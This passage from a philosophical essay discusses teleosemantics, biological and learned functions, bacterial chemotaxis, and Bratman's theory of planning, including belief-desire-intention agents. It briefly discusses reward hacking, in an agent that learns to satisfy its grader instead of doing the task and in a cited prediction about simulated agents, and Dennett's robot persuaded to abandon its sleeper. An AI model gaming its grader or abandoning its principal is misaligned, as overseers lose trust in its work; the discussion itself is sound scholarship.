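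Dretske tried to settle such cases by appealing to learning. If a frog could learn to detect flies by their buzz, their smell and any number of other signs, its state couldn't be about a fixed list of signs, and the signs would have only the fly in common. Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, so it only ever uses a finite list of signs. The proposal also implies that an animal can't misperceive anything until it has learned something, which seems wrong for senses that work from birth.

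These disputes are less worrying for planners than for frogs. All sides agree that the frog's state is about something and disagree only about how much its content includes. The frog uses its state for only one thing, so many contents fit that use. A cook can smell, slice and buy leeks and notice that they have gone off, and little besides leeks fits all of that.

### Shea's account

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) adapts these ideas to the systems that neuroscientists study. On Shea's account, a system with representations must have a task, which is an outcome that it reliably produces in varied circumstances and has the function of producing. That function can come from evolution, learning from feedback, deliberate design, or the way a behaviour helps an organism to persist.

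Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains why Shea gives a list instead of a general definition. Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why it is there. But a leak in a gas hose might persist because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, and nobody thinks poisoning people is the leak's function.

The system must also perform its task by exploiting a correspondence between its internal states and the world. The correspondence can be a simple correlation, as between the frog's state and flies, or a match in structure. In a rat's hippocampus, place cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another, so the links between the cells match the layout of the arena. If the rat finds its way to the chocolate by using sequences that follow those links, the match helps to explain its success, and the cells represent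 places. A correspondence that the system doesn't use gives its states no content, even if a researcher can decode the correspondence. The rhyme information that Ma and Rui found at the line break would therefore not count as content in language models that didn't rely on it there.

On this account, Swampman has no thoughts at first but soon acquires some. His states begin to have functions once he has learned from a few mistakes or his habits have helped keep him alive. Davidson also thought Swampman would acquire thoughts given time.

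### Identical planners with different thoughts

All of these theories make function depend on a state's history rather than its material, so a silicon state with the right past could have a function as easily as a neural one. Suppose someone fills a file with random numbers and happens to reproduce the Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues trained. This accidental network solves the same puzzles using the same internal arrows. If functions come from selection and learning, its arrows are about nothing, even though the trained network's arrows are about boxes. The arrows in an ordinary copy of the trained network would still be about boxes, because someone would have made the copy from the original, as organisms make new hearts on the pattern of old ones.

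Many philosophers find this hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of philosophers who want a naturalistic account of the mind, in which Swampman was the most important reason for not adopting teleosemantics.

Physically identical things can differ in what they represent. In an example from *Norms of Intentionality*, Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon from memory, while José, a city planner, draws a plan for changing parts of the city. By coincidence, the two sheets match molecule for molecule. Where they differ from the actual streets, Joe's map is wrong, but José's plan isn't, because it shows what he wants to build. This doesn't settle the question about Swampman, because the sheets get their different meanings from what Joe and José had in mind, and a critic will say that thoughts don't get their meaning that way.

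Millikan argues in *On Swampkinds* that without history, nothing could determine what Swampman is thinking of. A long-arm functionalist might say that one of Swampman's states is about Davidson's wife because he is disposed to enter it when she walks in. Millikan asks which circumstances count, since Swampman would also enter that state if he glimpsed her sister in the garden or met a lookalike from Australia, and wouldn't enter it if she wore a good enough disguise. We want to say that those circumstances aren't normal. For Davidson, we can work out what is normal from the circumstances in which he learned to recognise her. Swampman has learned nothing and belongs to no species, so nothing is normal or abnormal for him. Millikan concludes that his organs have no functions either, and that thinking is no more his brain's function than making good soup for a cannibal.

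This is a serious problem for the simple dispositional theory, but dispositions can account for more than Millikan allows. Swampman would change his mind if he looked more closely at the sister, whereas a closer look at the wife would confirm his first impression. That difference is a reason to count his response to the sister as a mistake and his response to the wife as correct, without appealing to the past. This test fails with a perfect double, whom no inspection could expose. Only history can explain why Davidson's thoughts were about the woman he married and not about her double. So Swampman's thoughts may be about flooded fields from the start, even if he can't yet think about any particular person he has never met.

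In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan also argues for the role of history, against Dennett's view that predictable, rational behaviour is enough for belief. Suppose the marks on a visible corner of a sheet of paper match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if you thought someone had drawn it as a map. Similarly, Millikan argues, we expect sensible behaviour to continue because we assume that selection or learning produced it. If the behaviour had been sensible only by accident so far, we would have no reason to expect it to continue.

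This is right if all we can see is the behaviour. But someone who examined Swampman's brain would find the same machinery for comparing routes that Davidson had, and could predict, without knowing where the machinery came from, that Swampman would go on planning well.

### A coin machine in Panama

History can also change what a state is about while the state stays the same. Dennett describes a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A quarter puts it into a certain state, and so do some worthless metal slugs, though we count those cases as errors. Someone then moves the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard machine can't distinguish a quarter from a quarter-balboa minted between 1966 and 1984. The machine works as before, but now quarter-balboas are the right coins and a US quarter counts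 as a slug.

Dennett asks what the machine's state means when someone puts in the first balboa. He agrees with Millikan that the answer depends on how the machine got there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas, the machine correctly identifies the first one. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first response to a balboa means nothing, and its later responses are about balboas only once someone has noticed that the machine is useful and put it to work.

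The same reasoning applies to a Sokoban network that engineers connect to a real warehouse. If they chose the network because it could steer crates, its arrows are about crates from the first push.

Most philosophers would accept this about a vending machine, but Dennett applies the same rules to people. Suppose Jones, who has lived among horses all his life, wakes up on a planet of schmorses, which only a trained biologist could tell from horses, and sees one through the window. Is he mistakenly thinking that it is a horse, or correctly thinking that it is a schmorse? Dennett's opponents believe there is a fact that doesn't depend on interpretation, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact, just as there may be none about the vending machine.

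### The robot and its sleeper

Dennett's other case is a machine that plans. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to sleep in a capsule until 2401. If you put the capsule in a fixed shelter, someone might build a motorway through it, so you put it inside a giant robot that can move. You won't be awake to give instructions, so the robot has to find energy, anticipate danger and make its own plans. It may need to ally with robots that are protecting other sleepers. Some of its projects could last a century, and another robot might persuade it to abandon you.

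Many people would say that the robot has only derived intentionality, because you built it for your own purposes. Dennett argues that they must then say the same about themselves.

1. The robot's states have only derived intentionality, because the robot exists to serve a purpose that isn't its own.
2. Natural selection shaped us as "survival machines" for our genes, in Richard Dawkins's phrase.
3. We can adopt goals that conflict with our genes' interests, but the robot can also adopt goals that conflict with yours.
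4. So if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.

Dennett concludes that our intentionality is derived from natural selection, a process that has no foresight and represents nothing. On his view, when a cook remembers that she needs cream, her memory has no more meaning of its own than the word "cream" written on an envelope.

The conditional in step 4 is more convincing than this conclusion. The word on the envelope gets its meaning from people who can already think about cream, but natural selection has no thoughts from which ours could get their meaning. So our intentionality isn't derived in the way the word's is. The argument works better in the other direction. If our origin in natural selection doesn't prevent our thoughts from being about things in their own right, the robot's origin in engineering needn't prevent its states from being about things in their own right either.

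An opponent might answer that engineers, unlike natural selection, have thoughts, and that the robot's states get their meaning from those thoughts. This is plausible for a coin machine, whose designers were thinking about quarters, but much less so for a robot that, in 2250, plans a route around a dam nobody had thought of when you fell asleep.

John Searle would reject the comparison between selection and design. He held that functions exist only relative to the interests of observers, so natural selection can't give our thoughts a purpose that would give them meaning. He traced intentionality to the brain's causal powers, which implies that Swampman could think immediately and that the robot could not unless it duplicated those powers. Dennett suspects that such views rest on confidence that we can tell by introspection what we mean. He finds the same confidence in Saul Kripke, who thought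 that he knew directly what he meant by "plus". If meaning depends partly on history, we can't reliably discover it by introspection.

Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle about artefacts, and prompted Dennett's essay by dismissing the coin machine as irrelevant. Fodor wanted to explain error without appealing to evolution. On his account, a cow that he mistakes for a horse causes him to say "horse" only because horses do, whereas horses would cause him to say it even if cows never did.

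Dennett replies that this doesn't show that the word means "horse" and not "horse or anything that looks like one". The objection is fair for schmorses, but less so for a cow that Fodor would recognise at closer range. The robot is a bigger problem for Fodor, because his test concerns how one causal connection depends on another, and the robot's mistakes could depend on its correct responses in the same way. The test therefore gives no reason to grant original intentionality to people and deny it to the robot.

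Dretske conceded more, telling Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have any when it was first made. Fodor asked when the learning period is supposed to end, since on Dretske's theory a state can misrepresent only after that, and nothing marks its end. Dennett asked why learning should be special. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest without having learned anything. If trial and error within one life can determine what a state is about, trial and error over many generations should be able to as well.

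Dretske, Fodor and Searle all wanted there to be a definite fact about what a thought means. Dennett thinks that if our meanings come from natural selection, there sometimes isn't one. He argues that when two accounts of a structure's function are equally well supported, nothing further could decide between them. Millikan accepts that functions can be vague but thinks the vagueness is limited. The frog's state may be indeterminate between "fly" and "food", but it is definitely not about lily pads. She also argues that a lack of evidence about what selection favoured doesn't mean there was no fact about it.

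### Functions from training and from use

Butlin applies the historical approach to artificial neural networks. Training preserves the settings that have good effects and changes the ones that don't, so parts of a network can acquire functions much as organs do. For example, AlexNet learned to sort pictures into a thousand categories. If it contains a pattern that correlates with pandas, the pattern's function is to produce the answer "panda", because training preserved it for that effect.

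Butlin doesn't think that AlexNet has goals, any more than a heart does. To have a goal, a system must have learned to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. One method that achieves this is Q-learning, which engineers used to train a network to play Atari games. The system keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action it moves the estimate some way towards correcting this error:

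*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the new state, *a*′ is the action that looks best there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the system gets no points for picking up a key and 10 points for opening a door with it, which ends the game. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects half of each error. The first time it opens the door, the error is 10, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. The system now tends to pick up keys because they lead to open doors.

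On Butlin's account, being able to plan isn't enough to have goals. A program that searches for the best action using a model its programmers gave it isn't an agent, because it hasn't learned anything. By this test, a classical chess program has no goals. Behaviour isn't enough either. Engineers could build something like a Swampman by training another network to copy the Atari player, giving it the right move for each situation. It would pick up keys too, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training would never have taken account of what keys are for.

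The verdict on the chess program seems too strict. The program compares the consequences of its options at every move, whereas the Atari player may just repeat what has worked before. Butlin acknowledges that psychologists use "goal" in a different sense when they contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit. The account picks out systems that have acquired a purpose by learning, whether or not they plan. Butlin also denies goals to language models that have only learned to predict text, because their outputs during that training don't affect what they see next. That reason doesn't apply to models that developers have trained further by reinforcement learning, which is now routine.

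A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, proposes that functions in AI systems come from the intentions of the people who design, deploy or use them. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next word. The chatbot fails at this function if it repeats a popular myth when asked about it, even though it has successfully predicted what people write.

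The abstract uses Roman concrete to answer the obvious objection that engineers can't intend anything for a network's internal parts when they don't know what those parts do. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because of tiny plate-like mineral structures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but the minerals still had the function of forming them, because this contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. Similarly, a state inside a chatbot can have the function of carrying information about grapefruit if this is how it helps the chatbot answer questions.

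The proposal suits researchers who want to know why a model fails at the job people have given it. It would also give content to the arrows in the fluke Sokoban network as soon as someone used the network to solve puzzles. But content that comes from deployers' intentions is derived, like the coin machine's. Researchers also need to understand models that don't do what their deployers want. If an agent has learned to satisfy whoever grades its work instead of completing the task, its training, not its deployer's intentions, explains what it does.

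### Norms that guide no one

If a state is about something because of what it is supposed to do, then content depends on norms. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argued against this dependence in 2009. They assumed that thinkers would have to follow such norms as rules. To follow a rule, you need thoughts about what it requires. Those thoughts would have content too, so you would need to follow further rules to have them, and so on.

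*Norms of Intentionality* accepts that this would be a problem but denies that norms of content guide anyone. A map of Eugene ought to match its streets, but the map isn't following a rule. Similarly, a belief is correct only if things are as it represents them. This condition is part of what makes it that belief, whether or not the believer is trying to get it right.

On this view, norms of content are only standards of correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that most defenders of teleosemantics accept this because they regard the norms of biological function as descriptive. If a gland is supposed to secrete melatonin, nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. Similarly, a planner can have incorrect beliefs without having any reason to correct them.

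Some philosophers doubt that natural selection can provide even a standard of correctness, because a lineage that dies out hasn't broken any rule. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, defends the existence of norms in nature but takes this doubt seriously. William James wrote in 1890 that survival looks like a standard only to an onlooker who cares about it, and that the organs themselves are indifferent. Bauer adds that the norms people follow affect what they do, whereas a norm of survival would have no effect on which lineages survive.

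Learning gives a better answer to this objection than evolution does. In Q-learning, the error is a number inside the machine, and it changes what the machine does next even if no one notices. But the machine corrects its estimates only against the rewards it receives, so training won't correct a state that misrepresents the world in a way that never reduces those rewards.

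## A bacterium: standards of success without planning

A Q-learning machine corrects its estimates against rewards that somebody chose for it. Nobody chose rewards for *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, yet it seems natural to say that the bacterium does well when it reaches sugar and badly when it doesn't. Some philosophers and biologists think this is literally true, and would be true even if nobody were watching. If they are right, a creature can succeed or fail without ever planning anything.

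### Running and tumbling

*E. coli* swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) describes its two movements. When the flagella turn counter-clockwise, the cell runs forward in a nearly straight line. When they briefly turn clockwise, it tumbles and ends up pointing in a more or less random direction. Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces a 1972 track that shows one cell making 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, so it changed direction about once a second.

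The cell cannot aim at the sugar. According to *How do bacteria know where to swim?*, by the German microbiologists' society VAAM, it is too small to sense which side a signal comes from, so it compares concentrations as it moves. If the concentration is rising, the cell delays its next tumble. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the sugar and one second away from it. A run towards the sugar gains 30 micrometres and a run away loses 20, so the cell gets closer even though each run's direction is random.

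The timing depends on a protein called CheY-P, which makes the flagella reverse. According to a Harvard University tutorial, the cell always swims smoothly when the CheY-P concentration is about 2 micromolar and changes direction constantly at about 4, while near 3 a small change in concentration has a large effect. When more sugar reaches the receptors on the cell's surface, CheY-P falls and the run continues. A slower reaction then chemically alters the receptors until they stop responding to the new sugar level, so the cell responds to changes in sugar concentration, not to the concentration itself. Somers, in *The Baffling Intelligence of a Single Cell*, calls this a simple memory that goes back several seconds, and says that bacteria can model their environment.

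The altered receptors record how much sugar there was a moment ago, but nothing in this mechanism represents where the sugar is or a different run that the cell could make, so "model" is too strong a word for it. A rat at a fork has cells whose activity traces the path it doesn't take, and *E. coli* has no known equivalent. Lyon (2015) reviews evidence that bacteria can also learn and anticipate, so they may be capable of more than this kind of steering, which biologists call chemotaxis. But chemotaxis itself isn't planning, because it doesn't involve comparing possible courses of action.

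### How staying alive could set a standard

Allen and Bickhard (2011), in *Normativity*, begin with a candle flame. Unlike a rock, which can last for millions of years without anything keeping it in existence, a flame goes out unless it has a constant supply of fuel and oxygen. It helps to provide both, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax and draws in fresh air. This is an example of self-maintenance, in which a system's own activity helps to maintain the conditions it depends on. Allen and Bickhard say that whatever contributes to self-maintenance is functional for the system, which gives a first norm, because a part can do its job or fail to do it.

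Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, apply the idea to organs. The heart's function is to pump blood because the lungs, liver and veins need that blood to maintain themselves, and the heart needs them in turn. Matteo Mossio and others have developed this idea of mutual dependence into a general theory of biological function. The theory refers only to how the body works now, so Swampman's heart would have a function from the moment lightning made it, whereas on theories that appeal to evolutionary history it would have none.

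The second ingredient is precariousness. A system is precarious if it will cease to exist unless its own activity keeps renewing it. The molecules in a cell constantly break down, and the cell has to build replacements. Hans Jonas, a twentieth-century philosopher of biology, thought this was where purpose enters nature, because a living thing has to do something to keep existing. Precariousness is supposed to explain why sugar is good *for* the bacterium, since finding sugar affects whether the bacterium survives.

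Life and death make a crude standard, however. Barrett points out that if the only norm is to remain viable, no viable state is better than any other, so a well-fed cell and a cell with ten minutes to live would be doing equally well. Thompson (2011) holds that bacteria swim towards sucrose because it is food for them and more of it is better than less, but he accepts that self-production alone can't support this claim. He therefore adds adaptivity, which Di Paolo introduced in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). An adaptive system monitors the processes that keep it alive and regulates them in response to conditions that it registers as improving or deteriorating. This is meant to yield a norm that comes in degrees and that the system itself responds to, which a candle flame lacks because it can only burn.

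Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, use a simulated cell to try to make "better" and "worse" measurable. They divide the cell's possible conditions into a viable region and a precarious region, where it will tend to die unless its surroundings change. For each precarious condition, they work out what change in the surroundings would make the cell viable again, and they call the set of these changes the normative field. They count the cell as following a norm when the effect of its behaviour correlates with the change it needs.

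A simpler, made-up cell shows how this works. It contains an amount *x* of an enzyme and loses a tenth of it every minute. Where the sugar level is *r*, it makes new enzyme at a rate of *rx*²/100 a minute, so it breaks even when

*r* = 10/*x*.

Suppose the sugar level is 3. A cell with 5 units of enzyme makes 0.75 more units a minute and loses 0.5, so it is viable. A cell with 2 units makes 0.12 and loses 0.2, so it is dying, and the sugar level must rise by at least 2 to stop the decline. If the cell soon swims to where the level is 6, it recovers. If it takes so long that it has only 1 unit of enzyme left, it needs a level of 10. In this sense, a cell can do badly while still alive, and the extra sugar it needs measures how badly.

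### Swimming towards a sweetener

Suppose someone adds a sweetener that fits the bacterium's sugar receptors but that the bacterium can't digest. Its runs towards the sweetener get longer, and it ends up surrounded by something useless to it. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that real *E. coli* swim towards some chemicals they can't metabolise and aren't attracted to some that they metabolise extensively.

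Heading for the sweetener could count as a failure because it doesn't bring about the change the cell needs. If the made-up cell does this with 2 units of enzyme, the sugar level stays at 3 and the cell continues to decline. A real sweetener might even harm the cell, since *Intestinal dysbiosis associated with non-nutritive sweeteners intake* reports that saccharin inhibits the growth of several strains of *E. coli*.

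The theory therefore allows for error, though not every error we might expect. A cell with 5 units of enzyme doesn't need its surroundings to change, so by Barandiaran and Egbert's definition it does nothing wrong if it spends a few minutes at the sweetener. If more food is better than less, as Thompson claims, those minutes are wasted, but the cell doesn't need the extra food to survive.

When the bacterium fails, it also isn't necessarily wrong about anything. For Allen and Bickhard, detecting sugar just triggers a response in the bacterium. They think truth and falsity first appear in animals like the frog, which may be able to catch a fly, eat a worm or jump into the water. Each of these possibilities presupposes something about the surroundings that can be false. On this account, the bacterium has standards of success but no standard of correctness for representations, so a system can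 have one of the two lowest grades of norm without the other.

In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims grants bacteria a weak form of aboutness. On this view, their internal states are directed at conditions they haven't met yet and must seek or avoid to stay alive, and intentionality increases with how far ahead a state can be directed. Fred Adams objects that these are hardwired responses to sensory information, because bacteria have no concepts. Requiring concepts seems too strict, since it would probably exclude the rat as well. A better reason for doubt is that the receptors respond in the same way to sugar and sweetener, so it is hard to say why the bacterium's state should be about sugar rather than anything that fits the receptors. The bacterium's need for sugar explains why the difference matters, but not how its state comes to reflect that difference.

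Other species are harder to fool with chemicals that resemble food. Egbert and colleagues describe a soil bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, that isn't attracted to such chemicals if it can't metabolise them. If researchers block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops swimming towards that attractant but still swims towards others, so its steering depends on what the food does inside the cell. Egbert and colleagues also simulated a cell with no sensors, which tumbles more as its metabolism speeds up. It therefore stays where it is feeding well and leaves when it isn't.

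These differences bear on William James's objection that survival is a standard only for an onlooker who cares about it. How well *A. brasilense* is feeding changes what it does next, whether or not anyone is watching. In the mechanism Adler studied, the cell responds only to what its receptors detect, so failing to feed would not make it leave the sweetener. If adaptivity means registering whether one's own condition is improving, *A. brasilense* is a better example than *E. coli* climbing a sugar gradient. The *E. coli* example is the usual one among enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the way living things sustain themselves. *E. coli* may partly qualify, because later experiments found that its responses to oxygen and a few nutrients depend on its metabolism.

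### Planning with nothing at stake

If bacteria can succeed and fail, planning isn't necessary for normativity. This is no threat to the argument from planning, which claims only that planning is sufficient. Some defenders of the view go further and deny that too:

1. A system has norms of its own only if things can be good or bad for it.
2. Things can be good or bad for a system only if its continued existence depends on what it does.
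3. A chess computer's continued existence doesn't depend on its moves.
4. So a chess computer has no norms of its own, however well it plans.

Barandiaran and Egbert say that the norms of existing artefacts come from designers, users or observers. *On the possibility of deep alignment (2025)* argues that only living agents generate their own motivation, because their thinking is inseparable from the physical processes that sustain them. It predicts that simulated agents will be prone to reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring).

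A bacterium that swims towards a sweetener it can't digest is a problem for that prediction, because it too is following a signal without getting the benefit the signal usually brings. People do much the same when they put saccharin in their coffee. Being alive evidently doesn't prevent reward hacking, so reward hacking in machines is weak evidence that they lack motives.

John Haugeland made a related charge in 1979, when he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". His subject was what it takes to understand ordinary language. He thought that to follow a story in which someone feels guilty or humiliated, a reader must be able to feel that way herself and have a life and a sense of self that matter to her.

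Haugeland's charge that computers don't give a damn and the argument from survival have different implications for bacteria, though people often treat them as one argument. A bacterium presumably doesn't give a damn either. If norms require caring in Haugeland's sense, then metabolism isn't enough to produce them, and most living things have none. If metabolism is enough, then a system can have norms without caring about anything, so the fact that computers don't care doesn't show that they lack norms. A critic of planning machines can use either argument but must defend each separately.

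### Machines that could die

The second premise is compatible with substrate independence. A flame is self-maintaining because of how its processes support one another, whether it burns wax, oil or gas. The definitions of self-maintenance, precariousness and adaptivity do not require carbon. If these are the right conditions for having norms, a machine made of any material could have norms by meeting them.

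A machine couldn't meet these conditions just by running a program. Egbert and colleagues' simulated cells "starve" when a number in the computer gets too small, but the computer is no worse off. The machine would have to really depend on its own activity. Dennett's robot, which has to find its own energy for centuries while its owner sleeps, comes close. If it also had to make its own replacement parts, it would be hard to deny that it had something to lose. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* discusses a simpler case, self-propelled materials that aren't alive but can follow gradients and avoid obstacles. They do some of what a bacterium does, but that doesn't show that they need to do it.

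A defender might say that a starved bacterium dies, whereas a robot with a flat battery works again when someone charges it. This is true of most robots now, but an engineer could build one whose memory decayed without power. That robot would choose its routes in the same way as one with lasting memory, and the same routes would lead to dead ends, so it would be strange if only the robot with decaying memory had norms.

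Defenders also have trouble saying how much self-maintenance is enough. For Allen and Bickhard, anything that helps to keep itself going, even a candle flame, has a "normative stake" in continuing to exist. But few people would believe that a draught is bad for the flame in any sense that matters to the argument. To exclude the flame, defenders have to require adaptivity, a kind of control in which a system detects how things are going and adjusts. Machines are good at control. In *Normativity and the Intelligent Matter Framework*, Crook proposes a test along these lines for artificial materials, based on whether their parts work together to produce behaviour that serves higher-order goals, which need not include survival.

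### Habits in place of metabolism

Human planners raise a different difficulty, because many of their goals have nothing to do with survival. If a prisoner on hunger strike plans how to keep it up but gives in and eats, she fails by the standard of her own plan, though she succeeds by the standard of metabolism.

Barandiaran and Rama try to solve this by finding a second kind of self-maintenance in behaviour. They compare a habit to a river that deepens its own bed. Each time someone acts on a habit, they strengthen the connections in the brain and muscles that produce the action, and they may also change their surroundings to suit it. A single habit is more like a parasite than a person. But a large web of habits that depend on each other needs certain conditions to survive, so an action can be good or bad for the web even if it doesn't affect the body's health.

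On their account, a goal is a temporary state that organises many smaller movements, and goals support one another in a network that needn't have a single aim at the top. They set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour. In the example of the cook's trip for cream, she has to set out because of the goal, adjust on the way, perhaps by taking another street if hers is closed, and finish appropriately, by going home once she has the cream or giving up when it makes sense to. An error is a failure of coordination within the network, as when she arrives at the shop without money.

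Barandiaran and Rama apply this to an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the baby watches, but the baby reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama say that the baby is pursuing a goal and that its ways of looking and reaching are no longer coordinated. This explains the mistake more convincingly than metabolism could, because the baby's health isn't at risk. It would also be odd to say that evolution forbids reaching for A.

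But a web of habits can be worth breaking up. A man smokes with his coffee, drinks coffee to stay up playing cards, and plays cards with the people he smokes with. Each habit supports the others, so quitting cigarettes threatens the whole web. If the web's survival sets the standard, he would be making a mistake by quitting, at least until new habits replaced the old ones. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that smoking harms his other habits, such as playing football with his children. But then how much he gains by quitting would depend on how many such habits he has, and it seems wrong that a man with fewer of them should gain less.

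It is also easier for a machine to have norms if they come from habits rather than metabolism. Unlike a network whose weights stay fixed after training, one that keeps learning from its own actions strengthens its habits by acting on them. Those habits could come to depend on one another, and on Barandiaran and Rama's account the network would then have norms of its own, even if it didn't eat or repair itself.

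### Needs and reasons

David Hume argued that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. Barandiaran and Egbert answer with an idea from Kant, deriving the norm from what makes the system's existence possible rather than directly from what the system happens to do. They compare this with the social norm against lying. If everyone lied all the time, communication would be impossible, so anyone who communicates relies on most people telling the truth.

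A bacterium needs sugar if it is to continue, but that doesn't show that it ought to continue. A tumour also recruits a blood supply and maintains itself, and a doctor who cuts off that supply isn't ignoring a reason that the tumour has. Knowing what a system needs gives us a standard of correctness, because it lets us say what would count as success for that system. An authoritative norm requires a further reason to want that success. Survival doesn't always provide one, as when a hunger striker knows what her body needs and still refuses to eat.

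Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, accepts that bacteria are agents but denies that they have the open-ended responsiveness to rational norms that thinking creatures have. Djedovic (2020), in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, makes a similar distinction. Simple agents respond directly to what their surroundings offer, while more complex ones sometimes have to take the world to be a certain way and act on that, whether or not it is so. The cook who believes there are leeks in the fridge does this when she goes out to buy only cream. If the leeks are gone, she is mistaken before anything goes wrong with the soup, and *E. coli* can't make that kind of mistake.

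## A person planning a trip: the rules that plans impose on planners

A planner whose beliefs are all true can still go wrong if her plans don't fit together. Since the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman has been working out what is wrong in such cases and why a planner should care.

Suppose a woman in Leeds has a job interview in London at noon on Friday, and £60 to spend on the trip. On Monday she decides to go by train on Friday morning. She hasn't chosen a train or thought about how to get from the station to the office, and she has no plans for the afternoon. Bratman would call this a partial plan, and most plans are partial.

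On Donald Davidson's early view, her intention is just a desire to be at the interview together with a belief about how to get there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency, philosophers of action now widely agree with Bratman that an intention is more than that. She may want both to go to London and to sleep late on Friday, and she can keep weighing one desire against the other. Once she intends to go, the question is settled unless something reopens it.

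### What plans are for

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, explain that settling questions in advance is useful because people and robots need time to think. The longer they think, the more likely the world is to change and make their assumptions false. If the traveller compared every possible way of getting to London, the cheap tickets might sell out before she finished. An agent with unlimited computing power would have little use for earlier decisions, because it could work out at every moment which action had the best expected result.

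Her plan gives her definite problems to work on, such as how to reach the station by eight. It also lets her turn down a friend's invitation to breakfast in Leeds on Friday without weighing breakfast against the interview. And because she can assume she will be in London that day, she can arrange to meet her cousin there at two.

Leaving the plan partial also saves effort. She can't foresee everything that will happen before Friday, so working out every detail on Monday would mostly waste time.

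### Inconsistent, incomplete and unstable plans

Bratman thinks plans can only do these jobs if they meet certain requirements. One is consistency: it should be possible to carry out all of someone's plans together if her beliefs are true. Suppose the traveller intends to spend £45 on the train ticket and £30 on dinner on Thursday, out of the same £60. Her plans are inconsistent, because she knows she can't afford both. There would be nothing wrong with just wanting both. She could also plan to buy the ticket and have dinner somewhere, because she could still choose somewhere cheap.

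Her plans must also be means-end coherent, which means that she must decide on the steps she believes are necessary by the time she thinks she has to. Suppose she believes that she can't afford the train unless she books by Wednesday night, and that nothing else will get her there in time. If she goes to bed on Wednesday night still intending to go but without having decided to book, her plan is incoherent. The same gap was harmless on Monday because she still had time to decide.

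Stability is different because someone can lack it without being incoherent at any one moment. Suppose she books the train, then hears about a comfortable coach and switches to that, then hears about roadworks and switches back. Each change seems sensible when she makes it, but she ends up with the ticket she started with, having spent £10 on cancellation fees and two evenings on timetables. She can also be too stable, as she would be if the train drivers went on strike and she set off for the station anyway.

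### A program that filters its options

Bratman wrote the 1988 paper with two computer scientists, David Israel and Martha Pollack, as an outline for building an artificial planner. Their design stores the agent's beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes for getting things done. One component looks for ways to complete partial plans. Another monitors the surroundings for changes and suggests options the agent wasn't looking for.

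A filter then checks whether each suggestion is compatible with the agent's existing plans. The agent weighs the compatible options against one another and adopts one as a new intention. It normally ignores incompatible options, but a second mechanism, the filter override, detects certain kinds of problem or opportunity. If an incompatible option triggers the override, the agent weighs it against the existing plan and may still keep the plan.

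The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than weighing the options. A designer could have it check only whether two activities overlap in time. A filter this simple will sometimes block a compatible option or let an incompatible one through.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie plans to fix a blank screen by replacing the picture tube, and brings a new tube. When it arrives, it finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Tubes are expensive, so the discovery triggers the override, and Rosie turns the contrast up instead. In another version, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable, thinks it over, and correctly decides that a repair would be slightly better. But the thinking takes so long that Rosie should have just replaced the tube.

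In a third version, there is a spare tube of a different type at the site, and Rosie installs the one it brought without comparing them. The spare is slightly better, and Rosie would have chosen it after comparing the two, but the comparison would have taken time that Rosie needed for other jobs. Rosie still does what it should, so a limited agent can be right to pass over a better option.

No setting of the override gets every case right. If it triggers easily, the agent wastes time reconsidering, and if it rarely triggers, the agent misses times when it would be worth changing its mind. A designer couldn't make it trigger at exactly those times, because that would depend on already having determined whether a change was worthwhile, which would leave the agent nothing to weigh up.

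A working program of this general kind already existed. *Planning Agents* names the Procedural Reasoning System of 1987 as the first of these belief-desire-intention programs, and many others followed. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs as representing what the system takes to be true, desires as representing what motivates it, and intentions as representing what it has decided.

Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes how Pollack and Ringuette tested the 1988 design in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes keep appearing, so the agent has to decide when to abandon the one it is working on. In one version, it compares holes by

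likely value = score / (distance to the hole + 2 × total distance from the hole to the tiles it needs).

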